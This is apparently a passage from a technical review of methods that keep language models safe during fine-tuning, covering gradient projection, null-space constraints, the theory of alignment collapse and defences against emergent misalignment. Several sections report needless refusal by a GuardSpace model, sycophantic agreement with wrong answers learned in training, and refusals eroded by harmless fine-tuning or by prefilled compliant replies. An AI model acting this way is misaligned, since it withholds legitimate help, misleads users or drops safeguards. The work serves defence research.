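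Chavan and colleagues measured the effect by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights for 60 Adam steps on eight examples. When they projected the gradient before Adam, 69% of the final weight change still lay in protected directions, and the loss on unrelated sentences rose by 0.72. When they projected Adam's output instead, none of the change lay in those directions, and the loss rose by 0.13. Their method blocks nearly all of the weight space, so the 69% figure doesn't apply to OGPSA, which blocks two directions.

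In *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain one way Adam undoes a partial projection. Adam divides the average gradient by the root of the average squared gradient. If projection halves a weight's gradient, both quantities halve and the step stays the same size. In a sequence of eight text domains whose gradients overlapped heavily, four projection methods had forgetting scores of 12.5 to 12.8, compared with 13.2 for ordinary training. OGPSA removes the whole component instead of part of it, so this exact cancellation doesn't apply.

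*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) had already described how forgetting returned when networks learned several games with Adam, and it projected Adam's output to prevent this. Sun and colleagues don't compare projecting before Adam with projecting after it, so some of the benefit of frequent refreshes might depend on how the projection interacts with Adam.

### Which abilities the reference data protect

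For DPO on Qwen, protection depended on the reference data:

| Reference data | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.57 | 73.43 | 63.22 | 87.52 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.94 | 73.21 | 62.48 | 88.74 |
| Truthfulness only | 3.17 | 74.36 | 61.74 | 87.54 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.28 | 73.07 | 61.00 | 89.21 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.35 | 72.79 | 63.40 | 90.68 |

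The truthfulness examples restored the SimpleQA score but did not change the HHH score. The helpfulness examples raised the HHH score slightly and barely improved the SimpleQA score. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference data should match the abilities an editor wants to keep.

Their SFT results fit this less well. The truthfulness examples protected instruction following better than the helpfulness examples, with IFEval scores of 62.85 and 58.04 respectively. In another run, they replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. SimpleQA scores still recovered, from 0.79 to 3.44, although the problems don't test factual recall, possibly because mathematics problems and factual questions both call for an answer, and their gradients may oppose the tendency to refuse. An editor therefore can't tell from the topic of the reference data alone which abilities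 that data will protect.

Mixing 10,000 UltraFeedback examples into the safety data also restored the SimpleQA score, to 3.49 after SFT and DPO on Qwen. But the model then refused only 35% of toxic WildChat requests, compared with 64% for OGPSA. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes without either method, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data mixed in.

### Differences too small to interpret

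Sun and colleagues say they report no error bars, and they don't describe repeated training runs. Some of their results differ between tables. For SFT with OGPSA on Qwen, the HHH score is 89.97 in the main results and 87.07 in the ablations, for what should be the same configuration. The score for DPO without projection is 87.52 in one table and 86.28 in another. As the number of reference examples rose from 50 to 200, the IFEval score varied by about 3 points with no clear trend.

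The 12-point difference in instruction following on Qwen is well outside that range, and SimpleQA recovered in every comparison on both models. Differences of 1 to 3 points are much weaker evidence. The MMLU scores are multiples of 1/1,400, which suggests a test of 1,400 questions. A score near 71% would then have a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the apparent loss of 1.5 points on Qwen could be chance. The ranking of the two best refresh intervals is also uncertain, because the SimpleQA scores for refreshing every five steps and every two steps differ by about six correct answers.

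### Protecting layer inputs during safety training

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents NSPO, a method that protects each layer's response to general text instead of an average loss. Like AlphaEdit, NSPO restricts updates to an approximate null space of the layer's inputs. It computes this space from 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks, treating eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. With an exact null space, gains on some examples couldn't hide losses on others, as they can with an average loss.

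They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that a safety classifier accepted. The success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while MMLU stayed at 71.7 and GSM8K rose from 81.7 to 82.0. Without projection or a penalty on drifting from the original model, the same training considerably damaged general abilities. These results aren't directly comparable with OGPSA's, because the training method and most of the tests differ.

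Niu and colleagues also report standard deviations, which they say cover three independent runs. But the GSM8K values match the sampling error of a single run on the test's 1,319 questions, so they may not measure variation between training runs.

In SFT on Qwen, Sun and colleagues compared OGPSA with gradient projection memory, which also protects layer inputs. The model scored 3.61 on SimpleQA with OGPSA and 1.06 with gradient projection memory, but its scores on MMLU, IFEval and HHH differed by about a point or less. Protecting more inputs also leaves less room for the safety training. When Niu and colleagues increased their protected sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general ability improved and safety got worse.

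## Benign fine-tuning that drifts into safety-relevant directions

OGPSA protects general abilities during safety training. Developers face the reverse problem when they fine-tune a safe model on harmless data, such as school mathematics or dialogue summaries, and the model starts answering dangerous requests. They then need to protect the model's refusals, and a natural defence is to keep updates out of the weight directions that refusals depend on.

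*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this defence offers false reassurance. According to its theory, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends training into the sensitive directions even when it starts perpendicular to them, and the damage then grows with the fourth power of training time. However, the paper's main theorem describes ordinary training, and projecting every step changes the conclusion.

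### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues measure a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the aligned model, with weights θ*, already matches the ideal probabilities exactly. The loss of skill after a weight change Δ is then the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which to second order is

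½ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix at θ*. The sensitive subspace is the span of F's top d eigenvectors. Let P be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying inside it.

If updates pointed in random directions, a step of length η would cost on average η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues, where n is the number of weights. With billions of weights, that is almost nothing. Real fine-tuning does much more damage, and the theory tries to explain why. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and H its Hessian. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

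- Low rank: the top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so training starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

Hg is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along g. Coupling therefore means that the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace, even though the gradient started outside it.

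### Why the damage would grow as t⁴

The proof uses gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously with velocity −g. The velocity changes as the weights move, and its initial rate of change is Hg. After a short time t,

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³.

Initial orthogonality makes the first term nearly zero inside the sensitive subspace, but the t² term remains. Weighted by F^½, the displacement inside the subspace has a size of at least

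(γ/2)t² − √λₘₐₓ·εt − O(t³),

where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of F. The skill loss is half the square of this displacement, so its leading term is γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which Springer and colleagues offer as an explanation for why safety seems to collapse suddenly.

A model with two weights, a and b, can show the effect. Suppose both weights start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is −a + ab, and the safety loss is ½b². The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so training at first changes only a. As a grows, the ab term pushes b down, and at time t, b is about −t²/2. The safety loss is 0.0005 at t = 0.25 and 0.0081 at t = 0.5, about 16 times as large.

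The general proof has a gap, though. The quadratic formula for the skill loss can be off by up to a constant times ‖Δ‖³. Since the weights have moved a distance proportional to t, this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The lower bound can then be negative, in which case it gives no information about the damage.

Changing the safety loss in the example to ½(b + a²/2)² shows that the gap matters. F is unchanged at the starting weights, and all three conditions still hold with the same γ. But the rise in a²/2 now cancels the fall in b almost exactly, so the safety loss grows only as t⁸. An appendix to the paper adds a requirement that excludes this example, but the main result omits that requirement.

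The fourth power is still the usual rate. If the initial overlap and the small eigenvalues are exactly zero, the outputs change by order t², so the KL divergence, which scales with the square of that change, grows as t⁴. The size of the damage depends on both γ and the curvature of the model's outputs.

### Projecting every step

If the developer removes every step's component in the fixed sensitive subspace, the total displacement has no component there either, so PΔ = 0 throughout training. This also removes the bending term's component in that subspace, and the drift theorem no longer applies.

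Springer and colleagues call projection a snapshot solution, and write that curvature coupling inevitably bends training back into the subspace it removes unless the projection is updated as that subspace changes. If the projection is applied at every step, their argument must depend on the subspace rotating as the weights change, and on higher-order terms.

For rotation, they assume that F changes by at most L per unit of distance. The standard Davis–Kahan theorem then limits the change in P to (2L/Λ)‖Δ‖, where Λ is the gap between the d-th eigenvalue and the next. This upper limit doesn't show that any rotation occurs. When they extend the drift theorem to a rotating subspace, they subtract a rotation term ρt² from the drift of (γ/2)t², so rotation can only weaken their lower bound. They describe this term as a minor correction, but it has the same order in t as the drift. The bound is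 positive only if γ exceeds 2ρ, while they require only that γ exceed ρ. They don't specify the size of the higher-order remainders.

Projection can still fail in the way they fear. An update perpendicular to the old subspace can have a component of up to (2L/Λ)‖Δ‖² in the rotated subspace, which again allows damage of order t⁴. The example also shows this, and the table gives the safety loss at t = 0.5.

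| Training | Safety loss ½b² | Safety loss ½(b + a²/2)² |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.0081 | 0.00003 |
| The starting direction projected out throughout | 0 | 0.0078 |
| Direction recomputed continuously | 0 | 0 |

A fixed projection protects perfectly in the left column, where the sensitive direction never changes, but leaves a loss of t⁴/8 in the right column, where that direction rotates as a grows. This damage comes from the curvature of the protected output, which β limits in the remainder bound, and would occur even if the fine-tuning loss had no curvature. Here the fixed projection does worse than no projection, because it removes the bending that happened to cancel the damage. The bottom row is an instance of Störk's result that moving perpendicular to the current gradients preserves the old loss exactly.

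As in CrispEdit, the update can also move along directions with small eigenvalues. This movement can increase the loss by up to ½ε‖Δ‖², which grows only as t² but starts earlier.

Several defences compute a subspace only once. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), which Springer and colleagues cite, freezes the components of each weight matrix that respond most strongly to harmful prompts and trains those that respond least. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fixes a subspace of the hidden states in guard models, which are classifiers that screen requests for other models. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a matrix on the aligned model and uses it to project each update to a feed-forward layer, so that the layer's outputs on harmful prompts stay the same.

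That last method, like gradient projection memory, protects layer inputs. Rotation of the Fisher subspace therefore doesn't affect its guarantee, but changes to earlier layers can.

In June 2026, four of the original authors described the theory more cautiously. The February paper had called the degradation inevitable, but Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write that curvature "can induce" drift and that static first-order protection "can fail".

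### Seven datasets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
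| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca instructions | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
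| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Every dataset made Qwen more harmful. LLaMA resisted some of them under LoRA, where the summaries and mathematics problems had no measurable effect.

To connect this harm to the geometry, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score for each weight matrix. They used a random projection to compress the total weight change to a vector v of 4,096 numbers, and estimated F in the same compressed space from the gradients of 100 safe responses. The score, vᵀFv, estimates twice the predicted skill loss. After full fine-tuning, scores were high for the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice, and much lower for the ordinary datasets.

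The match was incomplete even there. The selected Alpaca instructions did not clearly stand out from the ordinary datasets, although they made LLaMA almost as harmful as the bad advice did. The mathematics problems were in the low-overlap group but raised Qwen's harm rating to 3.42. Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, making the original Fisher matrix less reliable.

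They also found that F's eigenvalues fall off steeply, as the low-rank condition requires. But a matrix estimated from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample guarantees some of that drop.

The experiments did not test the distinctive parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues did not measure curvature coupling, which they say takes too much computation. They also did not track the damage over time to check for a t⁴ curve, or report the initial overlap ‖Pg‖. The overlap score measures where training ended, so it can't distinguish a path that bent into the sensitive subspace from one that headed there immediately. A developer can compute the score before testing for harm, but only after training, because it depends on the final weight change.

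### A first-order explanation

Some of these datasets may have overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start. Earlier researchers had selected the 100 Alpaca instructions because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues show how such overlap can force unwanted changes even in the kernel regime.

Gradient descent on a few examples moves the weights almost entirely within the span of those examples' gradients. Suppose that moving one unit in any direction within this span changes the outputs on other inputs by at least ω, as a root mean square to first order. If the edit has to change its own outputs by a total of r, and σ is the largest singular value of their Jacobian, then the average squared change elsewhere is at least a constant times

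(ωr/σ)².

A penalty on distance doesn't prevent this, because fitting the new outputs requires moving at least about r/σ. The result holds for squared error and for edits small enough that the linear approximation dominates. Awasthi and colleagues tested it on linear and simple non-linear models.

Projection directly addresses damage caused by first-order overlap. If bending or rotation causes most of the damage, the developer also has to project throughout training and keep the subspace up to date.

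Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. During training, they measured how far the weights moved along "danger directions", which they found by training a model on harmful data and taking the difference in weights. Movement along these directions rose quickly from 0 to 6.0, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.

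The fast start looks more like first-order overlap, since a t² drift would start slowly and speed up. The late collapse fits the idea that damage rises faster than displacement. But this isn't a direct test of the theorem, because a danger direction is not the Fisher subspace and a learning-rate schedule could also have shaped the curve.

### Changes in the final layers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the Fisher matrix before and after harmless fine-tuning. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, until it answered none of the dangerous requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, about 25 steps, and it answered 59.6% of the HEx-PHI requests.

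Fine-tuning on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data still raised the rate to 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples. This supports the claim that a safe-looking initial direction gives little protection. It doesn't show that the initial gradients were orthogonal to the directions that refusals depend on, because a gradient can differ from one harmful reference gradient and still overlap with those directions.

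In the original model, the top eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for SciQ, a set of science questions. Both estimates used 100 examples, so this comparison is better evidence that safety is concentrated than a steep spectrum alone. Safety training then reduced the top safety eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, it fell further in the middle layers but rose in the final ones. In the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, it rose by a factor of 11.2, while the top SciQ eigenvalue rose by a factor of 1.2.

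Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. When they decoded the model's internal states, the signal for refusing still rose across layers, but the signal for complying rose higher.

The curvature figures are harder to interpret because Guo and colleagues estimated F from gradients of the log-probability of fixed refusals. These gradients are small when the model gives the refusals a high probability, and grow when that probability falls. The flattening and sharpening could therefore partly reflect how likely refusals were, and the sharpening could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause. A change in refusal probability wouldn't by itself explain why the middle layers became flatter while the last one became sharper.

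They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. Little else lies between that state and the output, so this replacement would restore most of the preference no matter where the damage had occurred. Replacing earlier states restored less, which is better evidence because it means that later layers undid part of the repair.

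The fine-tuning also harmed abilities other than refusal: the Llama model's MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 47.2 after the same 100 examples. LoRA kept the HEx-PHI rate to 11.0% after 100 examples, but the rate rose to 31.2% after 5,000. Training that favours flat regions of the loss gave rates of 42.1% and 49.4%.

Refusals were easy to restore. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples reduced the rate of harmful answers to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights, although such a phrase already starts the refusal for the model.

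### Using curvature to restore refusals

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also treat the lost safety as recoverable, but report that fine-tuning largely preserves the geometry of harmful content. In three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the correlation between losses on individual texts before and after fine-tuning was 0.85 to 0.99 for harmful texts, compared with −0.06 to 0.55 for ordinary instructions and answers.

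They also moved the weights of a Llama model along two directions and mapped the loss on a 20 × 20 grid. They defined structural difference as one minus the absolute correlation between the curvature maps before and after fine-tuning. This difference was 1.46% for harmful text and 20.37% for general text. With LoRA, it was 12.79% for harmful text and 71.98% for general text.

These measures are based on the loss on harmful text, which can stay almost the same while refusals disappear. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses to AdvBench prompts from 1.4% to 25.5%, even though the correlation on harmful text was 0.995.

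The restoration method raises the loss on harmful text while limiting the increase in the loss on the fine-tuning task. Its update direction is

H⁻¹∇L,

where L is the loss on 50 harmful examples and H is mainly the curvature of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update where the task loss curves steeply and enlarges it where the loss is flat. CrispEdit instead blocks the steep directions entirely. Bach and colleagues approximate H⁻¹ for the LoRA weights and recompute it before each of three rounds of updates.

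| Model | Harmful responses after LoRA | After restoration | Task loss after LoRA | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 3.0% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.4% | 0% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Raising the harmful loss by plain gradient ascent left Llama-3.1 at 24.5% and cut its ARC-Challenge score from 51.8 to 30.5, so accounting for curvature made a large difference. The method limits the increase in task loss to 0.1 by default, but task loss on the test set rose by about 0.2 for two of the models. Restoration was also incomplete, since the restored Llama-3.1 gave harmful responses 63.0% of the time when an attacker supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 78.4% after LoRA.

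### Sharpness, shape and rotation

Springer et al. and Guo et al. agree that refusals depend heavily on a few directions, but they disagree about when those directions are sharp. Springer et al.'s theory starts from high curvature at the aligned weights, whereas Guo et al. measured an aligned model that was unusually flat and became sharper during fine-tuning. If this sharpening reflects a real change in sensitivity, then ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F measured before fine-tuning, underestimates the damage. A projector that ignores eigenvalues below a fixed cutoff could also fail to protect directions that later become sensitive.

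Guo's elevenfold increase and Bach's difference of 1.46% can both be true, because Guo and colleagues measured how sharply refusals depend on the weights, while Bach and colleagues compared the shape of the loss on harmful text. A correlation also ignores scale, so it would stay at 1 even if every curvature on the map grew elevenfold. Both groups found that a small update can restore most refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning leaves much of what the model needs to refuse intact.

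None of the three groups measured how far the sensitive subspace rotates, which determines whether a fixed projection fails. An eigenvalue can grow while its eigenvector stays fixed, and Bach's maps sum the curvature along two chosen directions. A researcher could measure rotation by projecting every step out of the original subspace, recomputing F during fine-tuning, and tracking how much of the total update lies in the current subspace. OGPSA's refresh experiments come closest, but they protected general abilities and recorded only test scores. Even an up-to-date projection might block useful learning, since Ponkshe et al. (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, find that the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

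## From protected examples to protected safety behaviour

A projection can exactly preserve a model's answers to 500 protected prompts and still change its answer to a prompt outside that set. Researchers have to measure whether the protection extends to the whole behaviour those prompts represent, such as refusing dangerous requests.

### Overfitting to the protected examples

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways to limit emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the bad behaviour from spreading beyond medicine by using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They deliberately kept this proxy data small and incomplete, because a real developer can't cover every situation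 in which misalignment might appear.

The simplest method mixed the proxy examples into the training data, sometimes with extra weight. Others penalised changes to the model's predictions (a KL penalty) or to its hidden states on the proxy text, or used DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. Gradient projection removed the part of each task gradient that lay along the proxy-loss gradient, much as OGPSA does. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA restricted the low-rank updates to chosen subspaces.

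Mixing in the proxy examples slightly lowered alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Azarbal and colleagues describe this as overfitting, in which fitting the proxy examples weakened the broader behaviour they represented. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs, ahead of gradient projection.

Mixing and the KL penalty used the same examples to preserve different things. Mixing trains the model towards answers it did not generate, some of which Azarbal and colleagues think were not very good. The KL penalty keeps all the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones. Gradient projection protects less than the penalty does because, like OGPSA, it holds only an average loss steady.

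In a second experiment, they trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and the model confirmed it. The model therefore learned to agree, and afterwards it also confirmed wrong answers that it was able to correct. The proxy data consisted of corrections to false claims about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best balance of all the methods, although the confidence intervals from six training runs were wide.

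The proxy data stopped the model from agreeing with wrong divisors only when it contained corrections of wrong divisors. Corrections on more distant subjects failed. In a toy experiment with a similar pattern, Azarbal and colleagues taught a Gemma model a rule for colouring points that depended on an accompanying word, then changed the rule for words describing positive emotions. Accuracy on all the other categories of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored the answers for that word alone. With five words, the recovery often spread to the rest of the category and beyond. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the edited words, recovered slowest. If this holds for real behaviours, those closest to an edit need the most protected examples.

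Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) got much more protection from a similar amount of data in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four narrow harmful datasets and added 5% of ordinary instruction data, or about 270 examples. Randomly chosen examples reduced misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 87%. The reduction was 94% when they chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. For the model trained on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 19.8% without protection, 4.4% with random examples and 1.5% with chosen ones. These figures come from single runs.

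They had filtered refusals out of the chosen examples, so the best protection did not come from the most obvious safety data. Sun and colleagues also found, with OGPSA, that the topic of the reference data did not reliably predict what it protected. The two studies of emergent misalignment are hard to compare directly because Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 out of 100, while Azarbal and colleagues set the limit at 80 and would have caught milder changes.

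Kaczér and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, but they applied it to the fine-tuning data, so it penalised the intended change. The model could not learn a task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, scoring at most 1% on the altered versions, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the penalty only to separate protected inputs avoids this direct conflict.

### Looking for safety in the weights

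If examples cover too little, an editor might instead protect the weight directions that alignment training changed. Ponkshe et al. tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. They used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version. They did the same for base models fine-tuned only on safe answers.

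Ponkshe et al. then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the finished update inside the top directions. These directions held about the same share of both updates as random directions did, whereas the harmful update should have concentrated there if they encoded safety. But that share had more effect than an equal share from random directions, improving mathematics after one kind of training and increasing harm after the other. They conclude that any change in the top directions has a large effect, whatever its purpose.

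Next, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and tried to separate the two by projection. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems, followed by a harm rating from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Random half of directions kept | Top half kept | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47%, 1.55 | 52%, 1.68 | 55%, 1.80 | 60%, 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 64%, 1.57 | 65%, 1.69 | 73%, 1.99 |
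| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 75%, 1.48 | 75%, 1.60 | 81%, 1.96 |

Ponkshe et al. report that harm and usefulness fell in proportion, but the match is only rough. Keeping the top half of the directions preserved 62% of the mathematics gain and 41% of the added harm in the smallest model, but 14% of the gain and 45% of the harm in the largest. No choice of directions reliably kept the gain and removed the harm. Removing the top directions reduced usefulness faster than removing random ones, but reduced harm at about the same rate.

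They also checked whether any other set of directions was specific to safety by measuring the overlap between the main directions of different updates. The greatest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates in the aligned models, and between the useful and safety updates in the safety-tuned models. If there were a shared safety subspace, the harmful and safety updates should have overlapped most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways.

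The last test compared hidden states on 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. This is weaker evidence against a safety direction, because the overlap score is an average over all the main directions. If each set has 100 main directions, a single direction found only in harmful prompts would lower the score by at most 0.01.

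Methods that search for safety-critical weights identify different weights depending on the prompts used. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied each published method they tested to ten sets of harmful prompts. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components (weights or neurons, for example) that a method identified with all ten sets by the number it identified with at least one. In most settings the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72, which is far above chance, since ten random selections of 3% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. But it fell sharply when they excluded components that also mattered for harmless prompts, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18.

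The source of the prompts strongly affected the overlap. With one method, Li and colleagues added the ten sets one at a time. The last set reduced the overlap by 3.3% when it came from the same source as most of the others, and by 23.7% when it came from a different source. A developer who checks a protected region only against fresh samples from the original source would therefore overestimate its stability. Li and colleagues did not test whether protecting a region found with one dataset preserves refusals on another.

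Image generators have a similar problem. *Keep It CALM* (2026) finds that a fixed subspace of unsafe meanings misses unsafe content that differs from the examples used to build it, and that removing a broader subspace damages harmless prompts.

### A null space built from harmful prompts

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, gives the strongest evidence that protecting specific examples can also protect safety behaviour more broadly. It runs harmful prompts through the aligned model, records the inputs X to each layer, and builds a projector P with PX = 0, as AlphaEdit does for its protected keys. Fine-tuning then trains only a low-rank update BA, which is applied as BAP so that the layer's output on X doesn't change. GuardSpace also initialises the trainable part from the weight components that respond least to harmful prompts.

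Its developers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly GSM8K problems but with 10% harmful answers mixed in. They built the projector from 520 harmful prompts and measured harm on different prompts, from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Method | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Safe LoRA (projection onto alignment directions after training) | 36.0% | 23.6% |
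| Penalty based on alignment directions during training | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace without its projector | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Removing the projector undid almost all the protection, while replacing only the special starting point with an ordinary one raised the rate of harmful answers to just 5.2%. GuardSpace also worked on other architectures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 9.6% before fine-tuning, 74.0% after ordinary LoRA and 12.0% with GuardSpace.

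The protection extended to other test sets, with some loss. Attacks from HEx-PHI succeeded 1.5% of the time on the original model, 3.3% with GuardSpace and 73.3% with ordinary LoRA. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful text about different groups, the rates were 8.0%, 12.9% and 77.8%. In a stricter test, the developers built the projector from ToxiGen prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested 340 prompts about disability. Two answers (0.59%) were harmful before fine-tuning, and the same number were harmful after fine-tuning with GuardSpace. With ordinary LoRA, 34.4% were harmful. The disability prompts covered a new subject but had the same source and style as the prompts used to build the projector, and Li's results suggest that a change of source is the harder test.

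The null-space guarantee can't explain all of this success. It covers the inputs that the model computes while reading a protected prompt, so the edit leaves its prediction for the first token of the answer unchanged. After generating that token, the model computes new inputs that are not in X. Protecting the first token may still preserve much of the safety behaviour, since Guo and colleagues found that starting an answer with a refusal phrase restored most refusals.

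The projector is probably not exact either. Most layer inputs in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, and even with only eight tokens per prompt, 520 prompts supply 4,160 vectors, more than the number of dimensions. The method therefore presumably treats small eigenvalues as zero, as AlphaEdit does. Protection depended on having enough prompts. The harmful rate fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4.4% with 220 and 3.6% with 520.

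The random-projector control is difficult to interpret. With a random projector, the attack success rate stayed close to 100% throughout training, while with no projector it rose above 20% only after six or seven epochs. A random restriction on the update should not make a model unsafe so much sooner than no restriction. The harm score also does not count needless refusals. In one published example, the GuardSpace model refuses to explain how to be a Grinch at Christmas, and the classifier marks the answer as harmless.

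Safety-Aware Gated Editing (SAGE) protects refusal directions in the model's hidden states instead of protecting prompts. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* describes how it first estimates these directions, then learns changes to the hidden states that improve a task while staying perpendicular to them. If r is a refusal direction, h a hidden state and e the learned change, then r·e = 0 and

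r·(h + e) = r·h.

This holds for every input, including prompts the developers never saw. But it covers only the edited layer, and the other changes in h could still weaken the refusal in later layers. It also depends on having found the right directions.

SAGE leaves the weights frozen and applies its changes while the model runs, so it isn't a model edit in the usual sense. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* reports tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adapted to the question-answering tasks ARC and BoolQ. Accuracy was competitive, and attacks from StrongREJECT, AdvBench and JailbreakBench succeeded less often than after standard fine-tuning or unrestricted changes to hidden states. Those comparisons show that the restriction helps, but not that the adapted model refuses as reliably as the original.

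### Why the results disagree

Ponkshe et al. derived their subspace from the weight changes of alignment training, which also teaches models to follow instructions, while GuardSpace derives its subspace from the model's internal response to harmful prompts.

The projections also act on opposite sides of the update. Ponkshe et al. multiply the update Δ from the left, giving PΔ. In the usual layout, this limits how the update can change the layer's output, but a harmful prompt x still changes it by PΔx. GuardSpace multiplies from the right, giving ΔP, so the update has no effect on a protected prompt x, for which Px = 0, but stays active for other inputs. A left projection has to separate useful changes from harmful ones, while a right projection only has to separate prompts that should keep their old answers from those that need new ones.

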